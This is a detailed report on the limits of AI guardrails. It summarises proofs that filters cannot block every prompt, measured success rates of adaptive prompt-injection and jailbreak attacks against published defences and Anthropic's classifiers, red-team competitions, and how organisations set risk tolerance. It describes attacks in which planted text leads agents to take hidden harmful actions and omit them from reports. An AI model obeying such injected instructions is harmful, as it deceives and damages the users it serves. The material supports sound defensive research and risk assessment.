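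The argument follows Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns the shortest program that prints a given text. A short program can print a million zeros, but printing a million random digits takes a program about as long as the digits themselves. Vassilev applies this to the prompts a policy forbids, which are infinite in number because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt. But there are only finitely many programs of, say, a billion bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts, it is true that no program that short prints them.

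If the checker could verify this for some prompt, someone could write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. That program contains the checker, some fixed instructions and the number one billion, which takes only 30 bits. If the checker and the instructions take ten million bits, the whole program is far shorter than a billion bits. It would print a prompt that, according to the verified proof, no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify any of these true statements.

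Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy", but this doesn't follow from the proof as it stands. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of a program, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. The theorem applies even to a filter that refuses every message, yet no attack gets past such a filter. The same is true of a filter that accepts only twenty approved questions.

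The paper also has a version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. This version has a further difficulty, because the search program has to be shorter than the programs it rules out, and a program that outputs a prompt never needs to be much longer than the prompt. A limit of a million tokens (pieces of words, about four characters each) allows prompts of about 32 million bits, while a filter with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits. In an ordinary programming language, a search program containing that filter would be far too long for the contradiction to arise.

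Vassilev's conclusion is nevertheless probably right for assistants that accept free text, for reasons the paper gives alongside the proof. Human language is ambiguous. One of the paper's examples, "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", could be a request for history, an academic discussion or instructions, and a filter may be unable to tell which. It is also impossible to test every prompt, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 sequences of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

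*IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026, and NIST announced the proof on 9 June. In the announcement, Vassilev says there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". NIST argues that organisations should therefore continue security work after release. It recommends that red teams search constantly for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails against each one they find, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

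Updating guardrails is good advice, but the theorem gives it little support. The theorem applies to the updated guardrail exactly as it did to the old one, so it cannot show that updating makes progress. The case for updating is economic, like the case for testing in NIST's 2025 catalogue. Vassilev's proof doesn't weaken that case, because it gives no method for finding a prompt that gets past the guardrail.

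Suppose a fraudster spends €20,000 finding a new way past the insurer's guardrails, and each use brings in €5,000. If the insurer notices and fixes the weakness after one use, the fraudster loses €15,000. If the fix takes a month and the fraudster succeeds ten times, the fraudster makes €30,000. The fraudster may also profit by using the same prompt once against each of ten insurers with the same assistant. NIST notes that attackers who find a weakness in one company's system soon exploit it in others, so it also matters how quickly the whole industry fixes the weakness.

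### Safe programs that a checker must turn away

AI agents often write small programs and run them, and a checker may have to decide beforehand which ones to allow. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proved that if a checker requires valid evidence for every approval and never approves an unsafe program, it must fail to approve some safe ones. Vassilev's paper, by contrast, is about attacks that get past guardrails.

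A rule might forbid a program from ever taking some action, such as deleting a customer's file. One program searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes the file if it finds one. It is safe only if no such number exists. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote. More generally, a program can run another program to the end and then delete the file, so it is safe only if the other program never ends. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no procedure can confirm that a program never ends for every program of which this is true. Violations are easier to confirm, because anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see it take the forbidden action.

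Confidentiality is harder still to check. No procedure can confirm every violation, or every case of compliance, with the rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. Someone comparing two runs may find that one has published less, and cannot always tell whether that run has stopped or is only slow.

With a time limit, all these questions can be answered, but in the worst case a checker that is always right needs about as long as running the program up to the limit. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. In a simulation, each of seven faster checkers was wrong about the program written to defeat it, at every time limit tried. Random programs were much easier to check. Of 2.2 million, 1.6% were unsafe, and watching the first 128 steps exposed every unsafe program among those the researcher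 could classify. An organisation that expects attackers should plan for programs written to defeat its checker.

Guaranteeing safety in this way makes a checker less useful. A checker that approves only programs with no delete command will never approve one that deletes a file, but it will also reject safe programs that contain the command and never run it. Among all possible miniature systems with three internal states, a check of this kind approved 71.9% of the safe ones. With five states, it approved 47.3%. An organisation may accept this loss for an agent that writes simple reports but not for one that maintains its software.

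### From an impossible guarantee to an actual risk

A proof that a breaking prompt exists doesn't show how hard it is to find. If only one of the 10^80 twenty-word sequences breaks a system, an attacker who tries a million random sequences a second will need more than 10^65 years on average. If one in a thousand does, the same attacker will need about a thousandth of a second. The theorems class both systems as breakable. Wolf and colleagues' result is the closest to a practical warning, because their bound on the prompt's length is only a few sentences and their method worked on a real model. Ball and colleagues' attack is fast, but it requires a very unusual model.

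The theorems also don't give the number of attacks or the loss from each successful one. In the earlier example of the invoice assistant, a filter that let some attacks through still cut the expected loss by 90%. An impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee that the filter will stop every attack, but it doesn't reduce that saving. A filter can therefore still be worth using, although the theorem is a good reason to distrust a supplier who promises to block every attack.

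Narrowing the language model's task makes a bigger difference. The insurer could handle questions about the status of a claim through a fixed menu, which none of these attacks can manipulate, and keep the model for questions that need free text. The theorems would then apply only where the insurer benefits from using the model.

### What formal verification can guarantee

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets an exact specification on every input the specification covers. This is compatible with the impossibility results because an organisation doesn't need to verify every possible program. It can verify the one it uses, or accept only programs that come with a proof.

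Pérez-Acle describes mechanisms already in use that work this way. The eBPF verifier examines small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, the part with the most control over the computer, and rejects any it cannot prove safe. With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program includes a proof that it follows the rules, which the recipient's computer only has to check. Both mechanisms reject some programs that are safe.

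These examples show that such guarantees are limited in 2026 to small programs with exact rules. The insurer could prove, for instance, that the few lines of code that fetch customers' files never fetch a file belonging to anyone except the logged-in customer. The guarantee would hold whatever the model requests, even after a successful prompt injection. No comparable proof can cover "never gives a customer harmful advice" until someone states exactly what counts as harmful advice.

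The wording of a rule also matters. Pérez-Acle shows that evidence can confirm a rule for every compliant program only if a finite record of what the program does is enough to show that it complies. "Never misuses a customer's data" doesn't meet this condition, because the program could always misuse the data in its next step. "Records a signed approval before taking any other action" does, because nothing the program does later can undo having recorded the approval first. But the approval could still be for the wrong payment. And a proof about the code that fetches files doesn't stop the assistant from following instructions an attacker has planted in the customer's file.

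## How tested defences have fared against new attackers

The theorems show that many guardrails can be broken, but not how much work that takes. Researchers measure this by attacking defences already tested by their developers. They mostly use adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs for a particular defence and adjusts until they work. A static attack is a fixed text, often written before the defence existed.

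### Twelve defences attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Some of the defences add wording to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after an untrusted document. Others train the model on examples of attacks or use a separate detector to flag suspicious text. Two rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. One, Data Sentinel, tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model doesn't.

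Nasr and colleagues used automated attacks against all twelve defences and held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of them by hand.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added wording | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% each |
| Added wording | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% each |
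| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% each |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

By comparison, static attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

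The high rates are the share of test cases in which the attacker eventually found something that worked. They don't mean that 96 of the next 100 attacks on a company using MetaSecAlign would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence. When they attacked detectors, they gave their program the detector's confidence score, which a commercial service might well hide. They also warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the test cases differed. They still consider detectors worth having, because detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. But the original near-zero rates were clearly no guide to what a determined attacker could do.

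On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants between them succeeded every time. This compares one program with a group of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person would do better than the program.

Other researchers have found smaller gaps between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks raised the average success rate across several defences, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 percentage points on another. Adaptive attacks on the strongest of these defences succeeded at most 50% of the time, well below the rates that Nasr and colleagues reached. The two studies used different models and attack programs, so a measured rate depends a good deal on the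 attacker. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences tested.

One defence did hold. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but one that used ordinary program code to check each reply before the user received it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. By the 3/n rule, this puts an upper limit of 0.02% on the success rate, though only for attacks like those in the test. The check probably worked so well because developers can specify exactly which secrets the program should look for. The insurer could check replies for other customers' policy numbers in the same way, but it couldn't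 list all possible bad advice.

### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a month-long competition in spring 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings such as shopping and healthcare. They made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which made an agent break its rules. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour.

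About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The paper reports a higher overall figure, 12.7%, because it counts successes per session, and a session could include several attempts. Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. This is a concern for companies whose agents process email or web pages from strangers.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per forbidden behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models failed on nearly all of them. Attacks developed against one model often worked on others, especially those from the same company. An insurer that uses a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects, because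 the same text could get past both.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition devoted to indirect attacks. To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. For example, an agent might mark an urgent email about a contract as read, then leave it out of its summary for the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

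For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts. If participants had been running out of weaknesses to exploit, the rise should have slowed. Part of the explanation may be that the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so participants could slightly reword a working attack and count it again. Still, there was little sign that three weeks of attacks had nearly exhausted the models' weaknesses.

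Participants had advantages that most real attackers lack. They could see the conversation they were inserting text into, and they knew which action they had to make the agent take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, since a more skilled attacker with the same information could have done better.

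### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its constitutional classifiers from before and after outsiders broke them. These filters check what users send to a model and what the model replies, to stop people from obtaining instructions for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that another model produces using a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, the "constitution".

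The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Someone without scientific training would need many correct answers to make a weapon, so one answer is of limited use.

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's announcement of the same name (2025), 183 of them were active over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. No participant got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though some extracted harmful information.

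An apparent universal jailbreak in one report resulted from a programming error that let the system send the user up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed the error.

The prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run, so Anthropic developed a cheaper version. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one. In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

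The public effort was no larger than the private one, which had found no universal jailbreak. However, a test that finds no jailbreak gives little assurance against attackers who try as hard as the testers did. The two tests also had different questions and rules. In the public challenge, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have repaired them or investigated suspicious users.

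In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested later versions of the classifiers by paying people to attack them. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
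|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter that checks replies together with requests | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version, which also uses the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

In about 1,700 hours of attacks, no one found a universal jailbreak for the final version. It refused only 0.05% of real queries and used 3.5% as much computation as the version with separate filters.

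However, the vulnerability counts are small. If the final version were as weak as the one with separate filters, 198,000 queries would reveal between three and four vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The calculation also assumes that queries are independent, which real ones are not, so the evidence is even weaker. The final version is probably more robust, but this test alone is not enough to show that.

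Cunningham and colleagues also mention in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table, using automated tools and a good deal of effort. The paid participants had found none in their long test.

What a test counts as a successful attack also matters. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the original test rewarded only universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that got answers to only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's choice is reasonable for weapons, for the reason given above. But the insurer has a data breach if its assistant reveals even one customer's medical file, so a result of "no universal jailbreak" would be of little use to it.

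### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to break a system. In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies compared two models released six months apart. The experts needed about ten minutes to break the earlier model, because an attack that was already public worked on it, and more than seven hours to break the later one. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes this as a 40-fold difference and reports that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

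Protection varies by type of request and by company. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break for requests related to biological weapons but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours to break. If attackers can download a model and change its internal numbers, they can remove the guardrails altogether.

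Davies attributes the progress to companies' investment in specific defences, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. A company that buys a more capable model therefore can't assume it is harder to attack.

Davies calls time a rough metric, and it depends on one team's skill, which improves with practice. But it reflects the cost of an attack better than a success rate does. If an expert's time is worth €200 an hour, ten minutes costs about €33 and seven hours costs €1,400. The higher cost would put off someone who is merely curious, but not the fraudster in the earlier example, who makes €5,000 from each successful use.

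### Prompt injection at the end of 2026

By autumn 2026, the newest models resisted known prompt injections very well. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google DeepMind's October safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. When testers reused attacks from the public competitions, fewer than 1% worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

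Kurakin and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, asked whether this meant the problem was solved. They built 100 scenarios in which an AI agent does a routine task and receives data containing planted text. In one, the agent books a tutoring session, and the text is meant to make it record invented blood pressure readings. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and built on one another's best attempts, with up to 320 tries per scenario.

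When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it broke 13% of the scenarios within 150 tries and 34% within 320. It broke 90% to 99% against three older Gemini models, and 99% against three models with downloadable weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). But the older Gemini models broke at most about 1% of the scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, so a company that had tested it only with those models would have reported almost perfect security.

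Attackers also benefit from experience. In most runs, the attacking agents used a fixed collection of strategies. When they could add each successful attack to the collection and reuse it later, the share of scenarios they broke against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 tries rose from 66% to 95%.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product, because the researchers switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini models. The planted instructions also asked for harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than a request to send money to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can combine several harmless steps into a harmful one. In their one test with the filters on, a weaker attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries. That test doesn't show how well the newest model and its filters would resist the strongest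 attacker.

The situation in late 2026 is much like the one Nasr and colleagues described a year earlier. The best models now withstand attacks that would have beaten their predecessors, but a stronger attacker still gets through. The differences between models have also become large enough to matter when a company chooses one.

### Testing inside organisations

So far the testers have mostly been people whose jobs or prize money depended on finding weaknesses. Staff who test their own employer's product may have other incentives. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it, at technology companies, universities and government projects.

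Testing usually came late. Eleven interviewees said it started after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and a delay. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another found a way into the software behind a weather prediction system, and the defenders had no means of fixing the flaw. The leadership was furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

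Some testers had little freedom to explore. One described checking a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators would target the worst. Testers were also often junior and outnumbered. One government project had six of them and seventeen senior engineers.

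Ren and colleagues conclude that companies struggling to keep up with competitors may treat red teaming as a "symbolic gesture" to satisfy compliance demands. Their study shows how this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. They recruited participants through social networks and then through those participants' contacts. More than half had under a year's experience, only two were women, and five were university researchers rather than company staff. Chinese content rules probably make keyword lists more common than elsewhere, and much of the work concerned offensive or false content rather than prompt injection. The study also relies mainly on testers' accounts, and their managers might have described the same events differently.

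### What testing achieves

Testing is still useful. The time the institute needed for a successful attack rose from ten minutes, using an attack that was already public, to seven hours. This supports the argument for testing in NIST's 2025 catalogue that each repair makes the next attack harder. But testing only has this effect if companies act on the results.

Test results are more reliable for comparing systems than for estimating how often real attacks will succeed. Kurakin and colleagues used the same attacker and the same 100 scenarios for each model, so the difference between 34% and 99% is informative even if neither figure applies to a real product. The insurer could compare two suppliers' models this way if it lets the attacker adapt to each.

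Once someone has found an attack, the organisation can run it again before every release to catch old weaknesses that return when a developer changes something else. Dziemian and colleagues compiled a set of 2,679 attacks from their competition and gave the participating companies the data on their own models. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked for a manager who told testers not to bother with published attacks because the engineers would have fixed them already. The testers could easily have checked this by running the attacks.

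Developers can also automate the search for attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained a model at OpenAI to attack other models and used it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection. They acknowledge that the attacking model has had less training on attacks that use several kinds of media or unfold over several messages, so GPT-5.6 may have gained less protection against those.

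Red teaming therefore seems to be for show at some organisations, but not in general. Anthropic's testers broke its filters, and the company redesigned them and published the results, including the failures. In the weather project the testers also found a serious weakness, but the response was to stop the test. Published cases probably give too favourable a picture, since companies choose which results to release. Customers therefore have reason to ask a supplier which weaknesses the testers found, which of them it fixed, and whether anyone could have delayed the release because of them. The answers are more useful than the number of hours the supplier spent on red teaming.

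## How an organisation sets its risk tolerance

An organisation can only use a test result to make a decision if it knows how much risk it is ready to bear. Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to read customers' emails and pay refunds of up to $5,000 without asking anyone. The shop expects 2,000 hostile emails a year, and in its tests 2% of such emails tricked the agent into paying. If each successful attack takes the full $5,000, the expected loss is 2,000 × 0.02 × $5,000, or $200,000 a year, which is ten times the $20,000 the shop's board tolerates.

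The agent is ten times over the limit, so the shop shouldn't launch it as it stands. But the board's limit is only useful if everyone knows which losses it covers, who can overrule it, and how reliable the $200,000 estimate is.

### Appetite, tolerance and threshold

Risk appetite is, in broad terms, the kind and amount of risk an organisation is willing to take to reach its aims. NIST's glossary entry *Risk Appetite* takes its definition from COSO, a group of US accounting and finance associations that publishes a widely used risk framework. Senior leaders set the appetite, often in words rather than numbers. The shop's leaders might accept some fraud so that they can offer quick refunds, but refuse to put customers' personal data at risk.

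Risk tolerance is more specific, and official definitions of it differ. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, defines it as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". NIST adapted this from ISO Guide 73, the vocabulary for the international risk management standard, ISO 31000. Another NIST guide, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), uses the US government budget office's definition, "the acceptable level of variance in performance relative to the achievement of objectives".

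The budget office's wording suits a target that an organisation can miss by a measurable amount, such as keeping a website running. It suits harm to other people less well. An agent sending a customer's address to a stalker is hard to describe as variance in the shop's performance. The ISO wording covers such harm, but "readiness" is hard to check without a number. An organisation can combine the two by stating the specific level of each kind of harm it is ready to bear.

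A threshold is a value at which the organisation has to act. Quinn and colleagues apply the term to risk indicators, measurements that show whether a risk is changing. The shop can't observe its expected loss directly, but it can count fraudulent refunds. It might set a threshold of two in any quarter. AI developers also use the word for a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

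These definitions were still current in early December 2026. NIST is revising the AI framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the changes the White House requested in July 2025 include removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but none of these affects risk tolerance. In October, NIST (2026) released a draft security handbook for executives that covers risk management across an organisation, and the comment period closed on 4 December.

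### What could be lost, and how

An organisation starts by listing what an attack could damage and who would bear the loss. The shop could lose refund money, staff time and its reputation. Its customers could lose their privacy, and they have no say in the board's decision. If the board counts only the shop's money, it will leave the customers' losses out of the tolerance.

Quinn and colleagues distinguish the primary impact of an attack from its secondary impact, which comes later. After a theft of customer data, the primary impact includes the cost of the investigation and of credit monitoring for the victims. The secondary impact includes fines and lost customers, which may cost more.

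Next, the shop writes down how an attack could cause each loss. Quinn and colleagues recommend naming four things in each scenario: the asset, the threat, the weakness and the consequence. One scenario might read, "A fraudster emails the agent hidden instructions, the agent follows them and refunds an order that never existed, and the shop loses up to $5,000." An entry that reads only "prompt injection" would be much less useful, because nobody can estimate how often it happens or what it costs. The FAIR Institute, a professional body that promotes measuring risk in money, made a similar point in its comments on the NIST drafts. Its *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* recommends building scenarios around loss events.

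Quinn and colleagues suggest starting both from what an organisation wants to protect and from its system's weaknesses. The shop will think of refund fraud if it starts with its money. If it also considers that its agent may follow instructions in any email, it will notice that an attacker could ask for other customers' addresses. A shop that used only one starting point could easily miss one of these risks.

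### Estimating the loss

The single loss expectancy is the loss from one successful attack, here $5,000. Multiplying it by the expected number of successful attacks in a year gives the annualised loss expectancy, here $200,000. If the 2% success rate is wrong, the annual figure changes in proportion.

| True success rate | Successful attacks a year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | $10,000 |
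| 0.2% | 4 | $20,000 |
| 1% | 20 | $100,000 |
| 2% | 40 | $200,000 |
| 10% | 200 | $1 million |
| 50% | 1,000 | $5 million |

The agent meets the board's tolerance only if at most one hostile email in 500 succeeds. Suppose the 2% came from 10 successes in 500 independent tests. The 95% range for the true rate is then about 1% to 3.7%, so the expected loss is roughly $100,000 to $370,000. Even the low end is five times the tolerance. To show that an improved agent meets the tolerance, the shop would need about 1,500 tests with no successful attack, by the 3/n rule. An attacker who adapts to the agent could still succeed far more often. The shop would presumably switch the agent off before losing $5 million, so the loss would then depend on how quickly it noticed the attacks.

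The number of attacks is harder to estimate than the success rate. The shop could look through last year's emails, but people were reading them then, so nobody had a reason to send prompt injections. Quinn and colleagues concede that risk analysis without supporting data amounts to "little more than a guess", but a rough guess may still be enough for the decision. At a 2% success rate and $5,000 per success, the shop stays within its tolerance only if it receives at most 200 hostile emails a year. If nobody involved believes the number will be that low, the expected loss exceeds the tolerance whether the best guess is 1,000 or 3,000.

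A shop that launches the agent without estimating the losses is still assuming they will be bearable. NIST similarly notes in its AI framework that being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean the risk is either high or low.

People can also get better at estimating. Quinn and colleagues recommend workshops in which a small team challenges each estimate, and training that asks people whether they would bet $100 on the true value falling within their range. They also suggest comparing past forecasts with what happened, which they describe as common in finance but rare in cybersecurity. A new kind of agent has little history to compare, so the first year's estimates will probably be the least accurate.

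### Ranges and false precision

Another objection is that numbers make a guess look more exact than it is. An example in a guide by Quinn and colleagues shows this problem. One expert estimates the cost of a phishing attack at $35,000 at best, $80,000 at worst and most likely $50,000. A standard formula gives the most likely value four times the weight of each of the others, which produces an average of $52,500. The guide then uses the three guesses to derive a range that it says contains the true cost with "68.27 % confidence". It prints this range as $39,000 to $66,000, but its own formula gives $45,000 to $60,000.

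Ranges are still better than single figures, provided they include all the important uncertainty. In another of the guide's examples, security leaders estimate a 50% to 70% chance of an attack on a payroll system, and a cost of $1.7 million to $2.4 million if it succeeds. The guide gives the risk as $1.02 million to $1.44 million, but this assumes a 60% chance of an attack. Using the full range of both estimates gives $850,000 to $1.68 million. The guide's calculation also leaves out the chance that the attack fails.

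The shop can find out which of its guesses matters most by changing one at a time and leaving the others at their original values. The ranges below are invented. The range for the success rate is wider than the statistical range because real attackers may be better or worse than the shop's testers.

| Input | Plausible range | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails a year | 500 to 10,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
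| Success rate | 0.5% to 6% | $50,000 to $600,000 |
| Loss per successful attack | $1,000 to $6,000 | $40,000 to $240,000 |

No single change brings the loss down to $20,000. The number of hostile emails affects the loss most, so the shop should improve that estimate first.

The expected loss is $2,500 if all three inputs are at their lowest and $3.6 million if all are at their highest, but neither extreme is likely. A Monte Carlo simulation estimates how likely the values in between are by drawing a random value for each input, multiplying the three, and repeating this thousands of times. Suppose the inputs are independent, each has a 90% chance of lying in its range, and each follows a lognormal distribution, in which doubling the central value is as likely as halving it. The expected loss then has a 90% chance of lying between about $11,000 and $810,000, and an 88% chance of exceeding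 the board's limit.

"About 88% likely to be over the limit" is a less misleading summary than "$200,000", but it is only as reliable as the ranges it is based on. The simulation also assumes that attacks are independent, which is doubtful because attackers return to targets where they have succeeded. It therefore underestimates the chance of very large losses.

### Stating the tolerance so that someone can check it

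"We tolerate $20,000" could mean per year or per attack, and an average or a maximum. Even official examples can be ambiguous. In the guide by Quinn and colleagues, a retailer's managers may permit website outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. Later in the guide, any outage of more than four hours for any customer requires corrective action. A two-hour outage that affected every customer would break the first rule but comply with the second.

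The shop's board could mean that the expected loss from fraudulent refunds must not exceed $20,000 a year. The expected loss is easy to calculate and to compare with the agent's benefits. But the board would learn little about bad years from an average. If the success rate fell to 0.2%, the expected loss would be $20,000, yet the shop would lose more than that in about 37% of years, assuming attacks succeed independently and each success costs $5,000.

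The board could instead require that the chance of losing more than $20,000 in a year be at most 5%. The success rate would then have to be just under 0.1%, half of what the limit on average loss allows. The two limits differ even more when losses come in clusters. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody finds a way to fool the agent, and in the tenth someone does and collects 40 refunds. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, which meets the limit on average loss, but the shop has a 10% chance of losing $200,000 in a year, which exceeds the 5% limit. The 5% limit is therefore probably better for attacks that others can copy, although it requires estimating the probability of rare events.

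An organisation can also set several limits, such as at most a 5% chance of losing $20,000 and at most a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million. To check an AI agent against them, it can use a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance that a year's losses will exceed each amount. If the agent's curve lies below all the limits, the agent is within tolerance. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) include a loss exceedance curve as an example of a quantitative measure in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*.

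Many organisations use ratings such as "high" instead of dollar amounts. They rate the likelihood and the impact separately, then look up the combination in a table. This is quick, and it works for harms that are hard to price, such as distress. But if "high" covers everything from $100,000 to $1 million, the shop could cut its expected loss from $900,000 to $110,000 without changing the rating. Two managers may also mean different things by the same word. The FAIR Institute recommends stating risk in money wherever feasible, while Quinn, Ivy and colleagues accept that a cheap qualitative analysis may be right for some organisations if it is accurate. Ratings have little advantage for the shop, because its main loss is already in dollars.

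Finally, the board could prohibit something outright. In one of the guide's examples, a university accepts that students will lose up to 10% of their laptops, but only if it bans sensitive data from them. The university can check whether a laptop holds sensitive data, but not whether a thief has read that data. The shop's board could likewise forbid the agent from opening the records of anyone except the customer it is writing to. "The agent must never be fooled" would be a poor prohibition, since no test could show that the agent complies.

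### Who may accept more risk

The shop then compares its estimate of the risk with its tolerance. According to Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, the organisation may accept a risk that is within the tolerance. If the risk is too high, it can reduce the risk or transfer part of it, for example by buying insurance. Insurance might repay the shop's lost refunds, but it wouldn't restore a customer's privacy. If neither is enough, the people responsible for the system can ask more senior managers to reconsider the tolerance. The organisation has to avoid any risk that it can neither treat at a reasonable cost nor accept, which may mean redesigning the system.

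The most serious objection to this process is that an organisation can change its tolerance after seeing the test results. If managers have promised to launch in November and the October results exceed the limit, they may simply raise it. But banning such changes would be unreasonable, because the original figure may have been a mistake. For example, the board might have chosen $20,000 before learning that slow refunds cost the shop $500,000 a year in lost customers.

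The shop can make it hard to hide a convenient change to its risk tolerance. The board can set the tolerance before anyone sees the test results, and reserve for itself the power to raise it. The head of customer support, whose bonus may depend on the launch, could then approve only an agent that stays within the limit. If the board later accepts more risk, it should record the new limit, the reason, who proposed the change and the date the exception ends. The board could still approve any level of risk, but it would have to do so openly, and after a large loss the record would show who had accepted the risk.

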